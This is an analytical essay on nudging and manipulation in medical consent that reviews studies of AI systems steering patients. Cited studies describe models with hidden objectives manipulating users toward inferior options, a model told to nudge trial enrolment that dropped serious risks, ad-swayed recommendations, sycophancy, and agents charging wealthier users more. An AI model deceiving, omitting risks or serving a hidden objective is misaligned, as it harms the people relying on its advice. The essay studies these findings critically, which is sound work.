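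In *Racial Bias*, Betty has early cervical cancer, which surgery would almost certainly cure. She refuses the surgery because she feels well, and she says everyone knows that people with cancer feel bad and lose weight. She also distrusts her doctor because the doctor is black. Kiener takes these details from a real case, then imagines that Betty regards white men from her own religious community as almost infallible. Her doctor knows this and asks a nurse who is one of these men to talk to her. He tells her only to take the medical evidence very seriously and then make her own decision. Betty looks at the evidence, realises how stubborn she has been, and agrees to the surgery because it will cure her.

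The nurse's influence fails all three conditions. Betty doesn't know why the doctor chose the nurse. She would believe almost anything he told her, and trusting people for their race, sex and religion is a very unreliable way to judge medical advice. Yet Kiener argues that her consent is voluntary, because the nurse only got her to consider the evidence, and she consented because of that evidence. Kiener concedes that her consent might have been invalid if she had agreed because she thought the nurse wanted her to.

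In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy calls influences like this one "nudges to reason" because they make people more responsive to genuine evidence. One example is choosing a source that the audience won't reject out of hand. Geoff Keeling objected that Levy hadn't shown that such nudges respect people's autonomy. Levy replied in *Nudges to reason* (2017) that Keeling had shown at most that they may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways and circumstances. Both positions are understandable in Betty's case, since her doctor got her to think more clearly than before but did so by indulging her prejudice.

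Kiener argues that nudging a patient into considering evidence can invalidate consent, just as nudging a patient into consenting can. A doctor could make some of the evidence very prominent, play down the rest, and leave the patient to draw the conclusion the doctor wanted. Kiener uses this point to answer the objection that Betty's case doesn't test the conditions because the nurse nudged her into considering evidence and not into consenting.

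The other case, *TV Bully*, works the opposite way. Alan says publicly that people have a duty to volunteer for medical research, but he has never done so because he hates medical procedures. Carl, who runs a clinical trial, resents the hypocrisy. He secretly arranges to appear with Alan on live television and asks him on air to join the trial. Alan sees at once what Carl is doing. He is used to interviews and could easily dodge the question, but he is tired and doesn't want to displease Carl again, so he agrees after some thought.

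The influence here satisfies all three conditions, but Kiener argues that Alan's consent is still invalid. By setting a trap for Alan and cutting short his deliberation, Carl broke an investigator's duty not to sabotage the decisions of possible volunteers. Kiener adds that two established theories of consent support this verdict. David Owens holds that an influence invalidates consent if it wrongs the person who consents. Samuel Pufendorf, the seventeenth-century jurist, held that people can disqualify themselves from receiving consent by the way they obtain it.

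This case is less convincing than Betty's. One could say that Carl behaved badly but that Alan still consented, since he understood everything and could easily have refused. Kiener grants that such consent might count as voluntary outside medicine, but he thinks medicine should have a higher standard. Other readers may doubt that anyone could easily refuse on live television. Kiener replies that how easy it is to refuse doesn't matter. If you badly need money and someone offers you a million pounds for your sofa, you sell voluntarily even though the offer is very hard to resist. If someone threatens to beat you unless you sell, your consent is invalid even if you happen to be good at resisting threats.

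### Justifying the nudge to the patient

Kiener proposes a single test to replace the three conditions, which he calls interpersonal justification. A nudge undermines voluntary consent if and only if the doctor couldn't justify it to the patient. The patient doesn't actually have to ask for a justification, and the doctor doesn't have to give one. But an adequate justification would have to show that the doctor followed three principles:

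- *Trusted partner*: the doctor doesn't abuse a position of power, and does nothing that the patient would justifiably resent if she knew about it.
- *Equal moral standing*: the doctor respects the patient's right to form, change and pursue her own idea of a good life.
- *Assisted decision-making*: the doctor helps the patient decide, for instance by explaining, recommending or speaking calmly, but doesn't illegitimately control her decision, for instance by exploiting tiredness or anxiety.

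Benefit to the patient isn't enough to justify a nudge. Kiener discusses a woman who refuses a vaccine because of conspiracy theories. Her doctor asks whether anti-vaccine propaganda might be a Russian or Chinese attempt to weaken Americans' health, and she agrees to the vaccine. If the question made her see that her way of thinking could support almost any conclusion, the doctor has helped her decide. If she just adopted the new conspiracy theory and the doctor encouraged it, Kiener considers her consent invalid, however good the vaccine is for her. Gorin and colleagues defend nudges by appeal to patients' best interests, and Kiener thinks their view would allow the doctor's question in both situations.

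The vaccine example also shows that the test is hard to apply in practice, because its result depends partly on how the patient reacts. The doctor asks the same question in both situations. They differ in how the woman reacts and whether the doctor then encourages her false belief, and the doctor controls only the encouragement. In Betty's case, the result depends entirely on her reaction. A surgeon needs to know before operating whether consent is valid, but Betty's medical team couldn't know beforehand whether she would think about the evidence or just obey the nurse, and they might not be sure afterwards.

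The test also depends on moral judgments that people are likely to dispute, so Kiener's principles make the disagreement more precise without settling it. He defines illegitimate control as pressure that violates a claim the patient has on the doctor. To apply this to "90% survive", we need to know whether the patient has a claim to see the death rate beside it, which is roughly what the argument was about. "Justified resentment" raises the same difficulty. Betty might well be furious to learn why her doctor sent that particular nurse, and Kiener would have to say that her anger wasn't justified.

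Finally, the test seems too severe on small faults. In Kiener's account, an influence that breaks one of the principles invalidates the patient's consent, and operating without valid consent may be battery. A surgeon who slightly hurried a tired patient would then be in the same position as one who set out to trick her. Kiener could count only serious breaches, but he would need to explain how serious a breach must be to invalidate consent.

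### Four versions of one page

Suppose a hospital thinks that an operation is best for most patients with a certain disease. It is choosing between four versions of a page for patients who are still deciding:

- The survival version says that 90% of patients survive the operation.
- The two-figure version says that 90% survive and 10% die.
- The prompt version gives both figures and adds that people often find a risk more frightening as a death rate than as a survival rate. It invites the patient to check whether her choice depends on the wording.
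- The photograph version gives both figures beside a picture of someone dying of the disease without treatment.

All four are accurate, and the hospital hasn't otherwise told patients the death rate. The table applies each test to a typical patient, who is anxious but able to think.

| Version | Transparency | Easy resistibility | Process rationality | Giving reasons | Interpersonal justification |
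|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival figure only | Doubtful: she sees the figure but not its effect on her | Passes on effort, doubtful on skill | Disputed: depends on whether the practice reliably serves patients' goals | Passes if someone with medical knowledge meant it as a recommendation | Probably fails: she could fairly resent the missing figure |
| Both figures | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
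| Prompt about framing | Passes: it names the bias | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes if the hospital shows it to everyone |
| Frightening photograph | Passes: its purpose is obvious | Probably fails: strong fear is hard to set aside | Depends on whether the fear fits the danger | Passes if the picture shows a likely result of refusing | Probably fails: it exploits her anxiety |

The tests give the most conflicting results for the photograph. It is the easiest of the four influences to notice and probably the hardest to resist, so a hospital that cared only about transparency could accept it. Saghai would probably not call it a nudge, because he excludes influences that try to control people by arousing strong feelings, such as a scheme in an Indian village that posted children's medical results in public to make their fathers compete. A defender of the photograph could answer that the disease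 really is frightening, and that a patient who feels nothing about it hasn't understood her situation. This is a good reason to describe the disease vividly to someone who underestimates it, but a poor reason to show the picture to every patient, since many are frightened enough already.

Levy's and Kiener's tests can give different results when a surgeon states only the survival rate. If she chose that figure because she thinks the operation is right for this patient, the wording passes Levy's test, because it is a sincere recommendation and the patient has some reason to follow it. It may fail Kiener's test, because the patient could still complain that she wanted the death rate as well as the advice. The surgeon can easily satisfy both tests by giving both figures and saying openly that she recommends the operation.

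The two-figure version passes all the tests, but it still isn't neutral, because one figure comes first and a patient may focus on the 10% and hardly notice the 90%. If the hospital is worried about this, the prompt addresses it more directly and, unlike Betty's nurse, does so openly.

A hospital could still misuse the prompt by showing it only to patients who are about to decline, so that people reconsider a refusal but never an agreement. Each of these patients would see an honest, helpful note that she could easily ignore, so testing the note alone would reveal nothing wrong. Testing for interpersonal justification is more likely to reveal the problem, because a patient who learned about the policy could reasonably ask why the hospital doubted her reasoning only when she disagreed.

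### Reflective and automatic nudges

The two-figure and prompt versions give patients something to think about, whereas the survival figure and the photograph work largely through quick reactions. *Ethical dimensions of healthcare nudges* (Shang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 23 works published between 2013 and 2023 and found a general preference for reflective nudges, which support deliberation, over automatic ones, particularly in clinical settings.

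The review doesn't report how many of the works expressed this preference, so it is hard to tell how widely ethicists share it. Most of the works were ethical arguments rather than experiments, so the finding describes ethicists' views and isn't evidence of how patients respond. The review also shows signs of carelessness, since its text gives the number of works from the United States as eight but its table lists five.

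Twenty-two of the 23 works raised concerns about autonomy. Only four discussed informed consent and transparency, two discussed fairness and one discussed the risk of harm. Four is surprisingly few, given that both sides of the debate treat transparency as a condition of acceptable nudging. The number may be low partly because Shang and colleagues counted worries about covert influence under autonomy.

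A hospital can sensibly start by preferring reflective nudges, but some nudges don't fit neatly into either group. Betty's nurse relied on an automatic prejudice to get her to reflect. The selective prompt encourages careful thought in each patient who sees it, but the hospital uses it to push decisions in one direction.

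## How AI systems steer people through the information they give

When an AI system writes a hospital's consent page, several parties may have influenced the wording without ever seeing it. With a printed page, the hospital chooses the wording once, and anyone can ask the person who wrote it to explain it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 experts discussed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. Besides attackers, the paper lists advertisers, platform operators, model developers and tool providers among those who can shape what an agent does through contracts, default settings or commercial incentives.

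### Instructions from the operator

The operator is the company or institution that offers a model to users. It can give the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that users normally don't see. A hospital might use one to set the reading level or forbid advice about doses. The hospital could just as easily use one to ask for answers that encourage people to join a trial.

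TU Braunschweig's *Can AI keep informed consent neutral?* (2026) describes a case study in which Rudra, Balke and colleagues had ChatGPT-5 write three consent texts for a phase I cancer trial, the first test of a drug in humans. They used a standard prompt for one text, told the model to be strictly neutral in another, and told it to nudge readers subtly towards enrolling in the third. They compared how the texts dealt with voluntariness, risks and discomforts, potential benefits, and scientific and social value.

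The nudged text emphasised intensive monitoring, reversibility and the value of contributing to science. It left out serious risks, including bleeding and QT prolongation, a disturbance of the heart's electrical cycle that can lead to dangerous rhythms. The standard and neutral texts mentioned both of these risks.

TU Braunschweig describes this as the effect of small shifts in language that changed no facts, but that understates the importance of the omitted risks. Someone who joins a trial without knowing that the drug can cause bleeding isn't adequately informed, so her consent would be defective even if the friendly wording had no effect on her. A text that praised the monitoring but kept the risks would have better tested whether nudging alone makes consent involuntary.

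This exploratory study covered one trial and one model, and it compared texts rather than readers' decisions, so we can't use it to estimate how often the model would drop the risks or how many more people would enrol. The standard prompt produced a text that included the risks, which is mildly reassuring. But a busy recruiter who asked for a more encouraging version might not compare it line by line with the original, which is one reason Rudra and colleagues want independent scrutiny of how operators instruct and tune these models.

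Recruiters have good motives for rewriting trial information to encourage participation. *Evaluating AI-Mediated Health Communication via Large Language Model–Based Frequently Asked Questions Rewriting* examines rewriting a trial's FAQs for this purpose. It notes that low enrolment in some groups makes trial results harder to generalise, and it cites research that long or complex explanations add to older adults' concerns about taking part. If people refuse because they can't follow the leaflet, a clearer one helps them. But enrolment can also rise because the rewrite left out a risk such as bleeding, and a sponsor who counts only enrolments can't tell whether people understood the trial better or were told less about its risks.

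### Advertisements that the model reads

Material added to a model's input can also steer its answers. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested 12 AI models, from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. They presented each case either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement, and changed nothing else. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. In four cases they went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it.

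The average comes from 258,559 responses, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The shift was often between treatments that were all clinically appropriate, and the advertisements didn't clearly increase recommendations for unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs. A doctor who checked the answers against guidelines would therefore find little wrong with many of them. In a subset of free-text answers, the models mentioned the advertisement only 29.9% of the time, though they repeated its claims more often.

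A patient who receives only the chatbot's answer doesn't see the label on the advertisement, so she will probably assume that the chatbot preferred one drug for medical reasons. If both drugs suit her equally well, the advertisement may not have harmed her health, but it may have cost her money, and she could reasonably object that someone had paid to influence what looked like medical advice. The researchers didn't examine what happened to patients' decisions, prescriptions or costs.

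Models may be sensitive to much smaller cues than advertisements. Cherep (2026), in *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges*, gave leading LLMs a decision-making task adapted from one designed for people. Dolan (2026), in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, reports that the models responded much more strongly than people to small changes in how options were presented. If that holds for medical material, a clinic that arranged its web page to favour one treatment might influence a chatbot that summarised the page more than it influenced human visitors.

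### Habits from training

A model can steer people even without instructions to do so or any advertising. Jenkins and colleagues point to evidence that training a model to please its users can make it sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters them at the expense of the truth. In a *Science* article, Cheng (2026) found that AI models asked for personal advice affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. Stanford (2026) reports that developers can reduce this tendency, and that making a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

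A patient deciding whether to have an operation might therefore hear more of the reasons for the choice they already favour, even if nobody intended this. A company that trained its chatbot to maximise engagement could cause a different problem, because the training would reward answers that leave a worried patient with another question to ask.

Models also seem to have preferences, in the sense of consistent patterns of choice. Slama, Souly and colleagues tested five leading models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* and found that these preferences tilted the models' advice about donating to charity, even without instructions to favour particular causes. A model that similarly favoured treatment over watchful waiting could tilt its medical advice without anyone intending it.

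### Selection, order, framing and tone

All of these sources influence patients through choices that human writers also make. An LLM answering a question about an operation might list surgery first, give the survival rate but not the death rate, spend three sentences on recovery and half a sentence on complications, and finish by offering to find a surgeon. A reviewer might accept each choice on its own, but together they make a fairly strong case for surgery, and an LLM can make that case without stating anything false.

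AI systems can steer people even through sentences that users think of as their own. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments in which biased suggestions from a writing tool shifted people's attitudes on social issues, often without their noticing. A patient who lets a tool finish her message to her surgeon could be influenced in the same way.

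Tone is harder to define than selection or order, but one experiment isolated several features of it. The Russian online newspaper Век (2026) reports in *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* that researchers at the University of Georgia and Pennsylvania State University built a health assistant called Aida and planted false claims in its answers. The 477 participants, all American adults, thought they were testing a new assistant based on ChatGPT, but everyone went through the same scripted dialogue. For some participants, Aida used greetings and small talk, recalled details from earlier in the chat, and displayed its answers letter by letter as if typing. The others saw a plainer version.

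The chatty version made Aida seem less cold and mechanical, but not more accurate or objective. People who found Aida less cold and mechanical trusted its answers more, including the false ones. Because all the participants saw false claims, we can't tell whether the chatty style made them worse at spotting errors or just more trusting in general. Greater trust would be good if the advice were sound. The experiment also measured only trust, not what people later did about their health.

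The researchers also varied whether participants could check the information. A "check this information" button that didn't work made almost no difference to trust. Participants who went through the check found the information much less credible. By the standards of transparency and resistibility, Aida's claims were easy to expose, since checking them took just a click, but when checking was optional, only half of the participants (61 of 122) did it.

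### What a leaflet can't do

A printed leaflet also selects and frames its facts, so it is reasonable to ask what AI adds. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, give three answers:

- The system can adjust its approach to each reply. If a patient says she is worried about the anaesthetic, the next message can deal with the anaesthetic.
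- Long conversations allow influence in small steps, some of them too small to notice.
- People can't review the vast number of conversations, whereas an ethics committee can read a leaflet before any patient sees it.

The system may also know a good deal about the user. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) argues that the personalisation that makes assistants especially helpful also leaves people open to inappropriate influence. In the 325,000 experiments reported in *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026), 13 AI agents with access to a user's emails and personal profile chose flights, health insurance and graduate programmes. Eight of the models systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users than for less wealthy users who made identical requests. Nobody had instructed them to do this, and some continued even when the user had asked for the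 cheapest option.

Recommending a more generous insurance policy to a richer person is unjustified when she has asked for the cheapest one. Without that request, it could be reasonable, because she might really want the more generous policy, and a good broker would take that into account. Hiding the user's financial details from the agents largely removed the difference, but hiding other details could increase it by up to 40% for insurance, because the agents relied more on whatever signs of wealth remained. A patient who withheld information to protect herself would have to guess which details mattered.

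It is less clear how much personalisation adds to persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) mentions one study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects and the number of facts in the messages mattered more.

Small framing effects add up when one chatbot advises many patients. Suppose its wording changes the decision of one patient in every hundred. Neither the patient nor her doctor could detect an effect that small, but across a million patients it changes 10,000 decisions. Doctors frame information too, but some surgeons are gloomy about an operation and others are cheerful, so their influences partly cancel out. When a single model answers everybody, its wording pushes them all in the same direction.

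### An adviser with a hidden objective

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised trial with 233 participants to find out how far people follow an adviser that is working against them. In hypothetical situations, some participants made purchasing decisions about a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop, while others decided how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

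Each decision had four options, and the researchers had designed one to be the best. When the decision was about a purchase, the other three were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the buyer's budget and one with a costly subscription. When it was about coping, they were withdrawal, venting and self-blame. Participants rated the options, talked with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

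There were three advisers, all running on GPT-4o. The neutral one had instructions to help the user. The second had a hidden objective that gave it 100 points for getting the user to prefer one particular inferior option, 50 for either of the other two inferior options and none for the best. The third had the same objective and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips, charm and false urgency.

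| Result | Neutral adviser | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to an inferior option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Coping: switched to an inferior option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Coping: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Purchases: found the adviser helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
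| Coping: found the adviser helpful | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

These figures come from the results section of the 2025 preprint. Its abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures in the top row, but the effect size Sabour and colleagues report fits the table. *PNAS* published the study in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises that version, in which the hidden objective raised people's odds of preferring an inferior option roughly five to eight times. The largest shifts were 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for coping.

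In the neutral column, more than a quarter of purchase decisions moved to an inferior option after a conversation with an adviser that was trying to help. The hidden objective therefore accounts for only about half of the 61.4%, which is still a very large effect.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough and that sophisticated tactics add little. This goes slightly too far, because the second adviser also had instructions in its prompt to reason about the user's beliefs and emotions, and about vulnerabilities linked to the user's personality, which participants had described in a questionnaire. It could have come up with some of the tactics by itself.

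They also take the helpfulness ratings as a sign that most people didn't realise they were being steered. This is weak evidence, since someone can find an adviser useful and still suspect it of selling something. Among those who discussed purchases, 13.2% with the second adviser and 28.9% with the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. Nobody had asked them about this, so the share who suspected one may be higher. Among those who discussed coping, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%, not reliably different from the 2.5% who suspected the neutral adviser.

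The participants were choosing for an imaginary person, so they had little to lose by following the advice. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues tested physicians on cases from their own field in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026), and the physicians were also quite susceptible to influence.

### Manipulative cues and changed minds

Google DeepMind's evaluation, which Akbulut and colleagues published in March 2026, is much larger. It distinguishes how often a model tries to manipulate people from whether its conversations change what they think or do.

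The evaluation builds on the definition by El-Sayed and colleagues, who use "persuasion" for both rational persuasion and manipulation and define each by the output and its likely effects. Rationally persuasive output is likely to change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output is likely to do so by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade people's decision-making.

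This definition of manipulative output is useful because people can apply it without working out what a model intends. The statement "90% survive" meets the definition's condition about biases if it works through loss aversion. But Hanna, Gorin and Renzo disagreed about whether it degrades the patient's decision-making, so the definition does little to settle the hard cases.

Akbulut and colleagues tested the model Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies on public policy, investment and health, with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the health studies, participants compared two fictitious supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one more effective and the other with a lower risk of side effects. They rated their preference from 0 to 100, learned more about the supplements, and rated it again. They could then give up part of a cash bonus for a trial supply,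 or ask to consult a health adviser.

Participants learned more in one of three ways. Some turned over cards with arguments that favoured one option. Others talked with the model, which had a hidden instruction to promote one option but was also told not to deceive. The rest talked with a model instructed to use specific manipulative cues. The comparison is useful for medicine because the cards work rather like a one-sided leaflet.

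To measure attempts at manipulation, the researchers used another LLM to look for eight cues in the model's responses. These were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people, making users doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model was instructed to use them and in 8.8% when it was instructed only to promote a side.

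Those rates come only from the policy conversations, because the researchers had validated the automated judge only on that subject. The list of eight cues also fits medicine imperfectly. It doesn't cover omitting the bleeding risk from a consent text or giving only the survival rate. It includes appeals to fear, although it may be fair to frighten a patient who isn't taking a dangerous illness seriously.

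The effects on people depended heavily on the subject:

- On public policy, both versions of the model changed beliefs and increased willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did. The two versions didn't differ significantly.
- On investment, both versions changed beliefs and got more people to stake their bonus. Orders to manipulate added something on only one measure, the strengthening of views that people already held.
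- On health, the model with orders to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards or the other version did. The other version was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. Neither version had a significant effect on what people did with their bonus or on whether they asked for a consultation.

Akbulut and colleagues are cautious about concluding that people are harder to manipulate about their health. They suggest that the model's safety training may have made it stick closely to its script, and participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants were choosing a sleep supplement, so the findings may not apply to decisions such as whether to have surgery. Results also varied between countries.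 India differed from the other two in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an average over all three may not describe any of them well.

Using manipulative cues more often didn't reliably change more minds. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change, while maligning others or casting doubt on the user's surroundings was associated with more. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Fear and guilt may have put people off, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. Either way, developers couldn't assume that removing every guilt trip from a chatbot would make it less influential.

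### When advice has little effect

Other experiments suggest that AI advice is less powerful. In Cheung (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants made a decision about a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. Donations didn't differ between the three groups, which suggests that patients could also find a chatbot convincing without changing their minds.

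In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Schwardmann (2026) studied 1,500 participants across 30 kinds of decision. The AI was measurably sycophantic and offered more considerations in favour of whatever people were already inclined to do. On average, though, its advice moved them away from their initial leanings, which most of the experts surveyed hadn't predicted. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect. The effect probably arose because even slanted advice contained information people hadn't considered.

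This is good news about ordinary chatbots, and it suggests that a patient wouldn't necessarily be better off with no advice than with somewhat biased advice. It doesn't conflict with Sabour and colleagues' results, because their advisers were instructed to lead people to a worse option, which is a much stronger bias than sycophancy.

### Harm without proof of bypassing

Sabour and colleagues fixed the best option in advance, so a move away from it counts as harm, at least within the hypothetical scenario. But that harm doesn't show that the adviser bypassed anyone's reasoning. If someone thinks an adviser is honest, hears that a product is excellent and changes her rating, she has drawn a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence. The voters misled by the Scripture-quoting politician reasoned in much the same way.

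The results count slightly against the idea that psychological tricks caused most of the change. Adding a list of tactics made almost no difference to how many people switched, and in the DeepMind studies, instructions to use manipulative cues usually added little. One-sided information from a trusted adviser may explain most of the change. On Noggle's account, that could still be manipulation, because the advisers led people into faulty beliefs. It also fits the definition of manipulation as covert influence, because the researchers gave the advisers a hidden objective. But the advisers would meet that definition whatever their effect on the participants.

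The DeepMind studies can't establish harm, because neither supplement was better for everyone. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it records any change in belief or behaviour, whether a guilt trip or a good argument produced it.

Honest advice from an AI can also have a large effect on people's decisions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent. For each of several decisions, the agent made the best honest case for one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

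The coin flip largely determined what these specialists did, even though no one lied to them or led them to a bad option, and they may well have found the arguments persuasive. A patient choosing between two reasonable treatments could be in the same position. She would have good reasons for her choice, but she would have had equally good reasons for the other treatment if the chatbot had favored it.

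An experiment to detect bypassing would need to measure more than the final choice. Researchers could have the adviser give weak arguments to some participants and strong ones to others. If both worked equally well, participants probably weren't responding to the quality of the reasons. Researchers could also reveal the omitted facts, or the adviser's objective, and let participants choose again. If a participant switched back, her first choice depended on not knowing that information. If she kept her choice, she might have been persuaded, or she might just dislike changing her mind.

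### One reminder, two purposes

Even a perfect measurement of an influence's effect wouldn't settle whether the influence was acceptable. Jenkins and colleagues imagine an AI agent that monitors someone's vital signs and tells her to stand up. They think this may serve her interests if the agent does it because the readings suggest a risk to her health, but may be exploitative manipulation if its main purpose is to satisfy her insurer's rules for customers' behavior.

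The reminder has the same wording in both cases and perhaps the same benefit, since standing up is usually good for someone who has been sitting for hours. The cases differ in whose interests the reminder serves and what the user understands about it. If she assumes that the device is meant to protect her heart, she will give the reminder more weight than she would give a message from her insurer.

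The insurer could reasonably reply that healthier customers cost it less, so its interests and hers largely coincide, and that she may have signed up for the reminders to get a discount. If she did so knowingly, the reminders don't seem manipulative. The reply is weaker if the arrangement appears only deep in the terms and conditions, or if she would lose her cover by ignoring the reminders, which may be closer to coercion.

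Sooner or later, the two purposes will also require the device to behave differently. Suppose she is recovering from an operation and her surgeon has told her to rest. A device responding to her health would stop telling her to stand, provided it had a record of the operation, whereas one enforcing the insurer's daily target would continue. Applying Klenk's condition means making this comparison and asking whether the influencer would have acted differently if the method had stopped showing the person reasons. A tester could simulate the recovery and see what the device did, but the woman wearing it on an ordinary afternoon can judge only from the reminder.

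## What a clinician can change between AI advice and a patient

The woman whose device keeps telling her to stand up could show the reminders to her surgeon, who knows about the operation and can tell her to ignore the device until she has healed. This simple form of human mediation works because the surgeon has information that the device lacks and doesn't care about the insurer's daily target. But a clinician may also pass on a slanted message unchanged or slant it further.

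### What mediation consists of

A clinician who sees an AI draft before the patient does can check it, add what it leaves out, adapt it to the patient's values, notice when the patient has misunderstood it, and take responsibility for it afterwards. These tasks affect the balance between nudging and manipulation in different ways, and a clinician can easily do one and skip the others.

Checking the content protects the patient from false statements, but not from the framing of a true one such as "90% survive". The clinician also has to check the draft against something other than the AI system. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, cite a test of ten LLMs in which asking "Are you sure?", without adding clinical information, made diagnoses less accurate overall. The models changed more correct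 answers than wrong ones. Di Palma and colleagues also want clinicians to ask what objective a system is optimising. That question is probably the most likely to expose steering, but a surgeon may be unable to answer it because she normally sees the draft and not the instructions given to the system.

A clinician can do more by restoring missing facts. In one consent text for a cancer trial, ChatGPT left out the risk of bleeding. A doctor could have fixed the worst fault by adding one sentence, even if the encouraging tone remained. But omissions are harder to spot than errors because the doctor has to remember what should be there.

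Even accurate and complete advice can serve a goal that the patient doesn't share. Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, recall the complaint that IBM's Watson for Oncology ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life rather than by quality of life. Critics called this "machine paternalism". A doctor can correct for this by asking the patient what she wants. Di Palma and colleagues warn against letting software infer this from her records, and think a predicted preference should prompt a question, not settle the decision. According to some theories, manipulation fails to track a person's reasons. Asking also makes these theories easier to apply, because the doctor learns which reasons the patient recognises.

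A patient may nod at "90% survive" without taking in that one person in ten dies. A doctor can check by asking her to explain the plan in her own words (teach-back). A chatbot can ask too, but *Augmenting research consent* (Allen, Schaefer and colleagues, 2024) notes that LLMs can miss non-verbal signs of confusion or reluctance. A doctor who notices these signs can slow down and explain, but could also use them to work out how to pressure the patient.

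A clinician who takes responsibility for AI advice gives the patient someone to question, even if the wording stays the same. *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, a study of public attitudes to AI in surgical consent, notes that surgeons in some countries already delegate part of the consent conversation to junior doctors while remaining responsible for it. A similar arrangement with AI would fit Kiener's test of whether the doctor could justify an influence to the patient.

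A clinician's signature alone isn't enough oversight of AI advice. Mourão and Juliasse (2026), in *Accountability for large language models in health care*, distinguish nominal oversight from substantive oversight, in which clinicians have the time, authority and support to question or reject a model's output. A surgeon who approves forty AI drafts a day is formally responsible for them but may not know why one gives only the survival rate.

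### Four kinds of doctor

How much of this work a doctor does depends partly on what she thinks her role is. In 1992 Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel described four models of the doctor-patient relationship, which Zohny and colleagues summarise:

- In the paternalistic model, the doctor's judgment of the patient's interests overrides the patient's preferences.
- In the informative model, the doctor supplies the facts and the patient chooses.
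- In the interpretive model, the doctor also helps the patient work out what she values and which treatment fits.
- In the deliberative model, the doctor acts like a friend or teacher, discusses which health-related values are worth pursuing, and may try to persuade the patient without coercing her.

An informative doctor would check an AI draft and restore missing facts, then leave the rest to the patient. An interpretive doctor would also fit the advice to the patient's values, and a deliberative doctor might argue with the patient about those values. A paternalistic doctor might check the draft carefully and then keep the phrase "90% survive" because it gets patients to agree.

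Medical ethicists now mostly favour shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient decide together based on the evidence and the patient's preferences. They disagree about how much the doctor should contribute. In *Choosing how to decide*, Abernethy (2026) contrasts a narrow version, in which the doctor informs the patient and respects her preferences without challenging them, with a broad version that allows recommendations and probing questions. The narrow version resembles the informative model, and its supporters hope it will protect patients from undue influence. That protection is weaker if the patient has already read an AI summary, because a doctor who only adds neutral facts may never discover that the patient has already decided because of the summary's wording.

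Zohny and colleagues suggest that an LLM could let patients choose the style of conversation. They had GPT-4 write a dialogue in each of four styles about a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer. The paternalistic doctor recommended removing the breast, while the deliberative doctor settled on removing only the tumour, followed by radiation. Even the informative doctor remarked that removing the breast "may provide peace of mind".

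GPT-4 wrote the patient's lines as well as the doctor's, and the published examples include only one dialogue in each style, so they aren't evidence about real patients. But they do suggest a problem with the proposal, which is that a patient who chose a decisive doctor from a menu might unknowingly choose a more drastic operation.

### Clinicians steer too

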